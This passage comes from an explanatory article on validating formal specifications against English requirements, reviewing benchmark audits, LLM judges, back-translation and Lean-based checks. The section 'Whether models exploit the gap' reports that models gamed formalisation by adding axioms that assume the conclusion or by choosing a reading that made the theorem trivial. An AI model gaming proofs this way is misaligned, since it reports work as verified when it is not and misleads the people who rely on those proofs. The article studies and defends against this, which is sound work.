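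Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, on CLEVER and investigated the cases in which no equivalence proof was possible. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. In 13 other problems, the English description had more than one defensible reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a different reading from the reference.

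These defects greatly affected the scores. With a prompt that included guidelines and examples, the Claude agent wrote a valid specification for 157 problems, but Lean confirmed equivalence with the reference for only 56. The count of 157 relies on the agent's own assessments, which Sosso and colleagues inspected.

Faulty references explain only part of the gap. On the 80 problems with sound references, the Claude agent produced a valid specification for 77 over two runs and matched the reference for 61. The equivalence test rejected about a fifth of the valid specifications. Sosso and colleagues then asked the agent to write a specification for every admissible reading of each problem it had not yet matched. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 problems but matched the reference for only 11 of those problems.

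The test can also accept bad specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent. Suppose one specification for `myMax` requires a result that is greater than both arguments and equal to one of them, while another requires a result that is smaller than both and equal to one of them. Both are impossible to satisfy, so each implies the other, and Lean will accept a proof that they are equivalent.

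The audit supports Miranda's view of proofs better than VeriBench does. When the reference was sound, the three agents wrote programs and proved them correct for 67.9% to 92.3% of the problems. These are small exercises, though, and the agents started from an existing specification.

### Judging a statement without a reference

Most mathematical theorems have no formal reference, so a judge has to compare the Lean statement with the English one. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested this on 227 statements from university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and if both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10.

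Their own agent, which could search Lean's library and read its error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. As in VeriBench, feedback from Lean helped more with getting translations to compile than with getting their meaning right. It accounted for most of the agent's gain in compilation, but the judges rejected nearly half of the translations that made up that gain.

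To check the judges, three people reviewed another system's translations of 59 randomly chosen statements. The criterion's verdict matched the reviewers' majority verdict on 54 of them (91.5%). The sample had far too few unfaithful translations to estimate a false-accept rate. Of the 53 translations that compiled, the reviewers found only six unfaithful, and the criterion accepted two of those. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that it rarely accepts an unfaithful translation, since 44 of the 46 it accepted were faithful. The reviews of their own agent give a better estimate, because they include many more unfaithful translations. Both the false-accept and false-reject rates estimated from those reviews are about 9%.

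Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as faithful. One translation left a property unstated because Lean's types already guarantee it. Both judges gave it full marks, but two of the three reviewers rejected it. Across the sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, so a judge could hardly agree with all of them much more often than this one did.

A fixed judge also becomes less useful as translators improve. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. A further review of its 54 rejections found that only four were due to translation errors and that most of the others were mistakes by the judge. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly assessing its own work. The review also covered only rejected translations, so it could not find errors that GPT-5.2 had missed.

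### Translating the statement back into English

A judge that has just read "sort a list" may take the specification to describe sorting even when it doesn't. For example, a specification might require only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order.

In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to remove this expectation by splitting the task in two. One model describes the formal statement in plain English without seeing the original requirement. A second model then compares that description with the requirement, without seeing the formal statement. In one of their examples, the requirement was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification removed the last, and the first model's description made the difference obvious.

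The method would also expose the gap in the gold theorems for `myMax`. A blind description of them would be "the order of the arguments doesn't matter, and two equal arguments give the same number back", which is clearly different from "return the larger of two numbers". Renaming the function first would be wise, because its name reveals what it is supposed to do.

The test set contains 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four languages. Many of the unfaithful statements came from automatic edits, such as changing a constant or negating a theorem. To stop a judge from simply detecting edits, Amster and colleagues also rewrote faithful statements in ways that kept their meaning, such as adding a double negation. The table gives balanced accuracy with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

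| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same call with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Blind description, then comparison | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because the judge in the third row receives the same list. Showing that judge the formal statement as well as the description made it less accurate in all four languages.

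For Lean, the improvement came entirely from fewer false rejects. The published figures imply that the blind method lowered the false-reject rate from about 30% to 13% but raised the false-accept rate from 4% to 12%. A team that mainly worries about approving a wrong statement might therefore prefer the single call, or require both methods to approve. The benefit also depends on the judge. Among four judges that also saw the formal statement, the weakest gained up to 27 points from the description and the strongest gained nothing. Artificial edits may be easier to describe than accidental omissions by people and agents.

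### Using Lean to question a statement

Lean cannot determine whether a statement is faithful, but it can check narrower properties that help a reviewer decide. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that runs some of these checks automatically. The tool searches for a counterexample to the statement, then removes each condition in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. It also replaces the conclusion with `False`, a check that would catch `max_is_sum`. If Lean can prove the altered statement, the conditions contradict each other and the original theorem is vacuous.

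One of their examples is a theorem stating that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. When the tool removes the condition m ≤ n, random testing finds a counterexample with n = 0 and m = 1, which shows that the condition is necessary. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 + 1 is 1. In another theorem, the original proof still works without one of the conditions, and the English version doesn't mention it. A reviewer could reasonably reject the theorem for including that condition.

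On 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged as unfaithful on the tool's evidence were unfaithful. A flag is therefore a good reason to look closely, but precision doesn't measure how many unfaithful statements the tool misses. The commutativity theorem for `myMax` would pass all these checks, because it is true and has no conditions to remove. This kind of evidence therefore can't show that a set of theorems is complete.

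### Whether models exploit the gap

A model that writes both the statement and its proof could choose a statement that is easy to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this behaviour in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models received 303 logic problems in English, each with premises and a conclusion. They had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion. A model could game this task by adding the conclusion itself as an axiom.

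Kim and colleagues found no systematic exploitation when a model did the whole task in one pass. A model told to prove a conclusion that did not follow usually reported failure. A judge found that 95 of 124 wrong answers came from faithful translations. Hinting that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of wrong answers that came from unfaithful translations from 16% to 35%, although those shares represent only 12 and 17 answers.

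The results changed when the models first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to prove the theorem without altering either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. More than half of the added axioms that the judge classified assumed the conclusion. A program can detect added axioms by comparing the final file with the locked one. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed the locked text, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start, which comparing the files would not reveal. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that a certain reading would make the theorem trivial, and then used that reading.

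The study found no systematic exploitation, but this is weak reassurance. It mainly examined wrong or inconsistent answers, so it could miss an unfaithful translation that led to the right answer. The judge also overlooked some errors, such as a translation that turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Both models date from 2025, and neither was under pressure from a reward for completing proofs. Newer agents may not behave as well, given METR's findings about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol.

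### A procedure for reviewing a statement

A team can combine these methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. Try to refute the statement. Run the program on thousands of small inputs and look for one that makes the statement false. Suppose someone writes that `myMax a b` is greater than at least one of its arguments. The inputs 3 and 3 refute this immediately.

2. Test the statement on examples, including wrong ones. It should allow the result 7 for the inputs 7 and 3, and rule out 3. It also helps to substitute a wrong program and check that at least one theorem fails. The minimum passes both gold theorems, which reveals the gap without any proof. For the medical records function mentioned earlier, the tester could try a program that refuses everyone. It never grants access to a user without permission, so the specification also has to state who must get access.

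3. Look for vacuity. Find at least one realistic input that meets all the conditions. If none turns up, ask Lean to prove the theorem with `False` as its conclusion. Then remove the conditions one at a time and ask why each is there.

4. Compare independent formalisations. Have two people, or models from different developers, formalise the requirement separately. First check that some program could satisfy each version, and then try to prove that each implies the other. An input on which they differ often points to an ambiguity in the requirement. A failed proof alone means little. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove the equivalence of 183 pairs of accepted translations and succeeded for only 113. Agreement is not conclusive either, because both authors may have misread the requirement in the same way.

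5. Have a person read the statement, along with every definition it depends on. The reader should write down what the statement guarantees before looking at the original requirement, for the same reason that claimcheck hides it from the first model. For important statements, a second reader is worth the cost, given how often the reviewers in *Beyond Compilation* disagreed.

The team should do all this before anyone spends much effort on the proof. It also has to repeat the review when the statement's meaning changes, which can happen even if its wording doesn't. In one example by Che and colleagues, someone rewrites the definition of a function that moves a number into a given interval. The new version behaves differently when the lower limit is above the upper one, but every proof still compiles and the theorems about the function look the same.

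ProofPatch deals with this by storing a fingerprint of each reviewed statement and of the project definitions behind it, after Lean has expanded all notation. If a fingerprint changes and the kernel cannot confirm that the old and new versions are equivalent by definition, the statement goes back to the reviewer. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive revisions of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The tool sent back 118 of 12,898 simulated review decisions. Every method that compared text either missed at least 38 of these or sent back at least 13 times as many. Reviewers can also lock a statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed. In 344 runs with an AI agent, no change to a locked statement got through.
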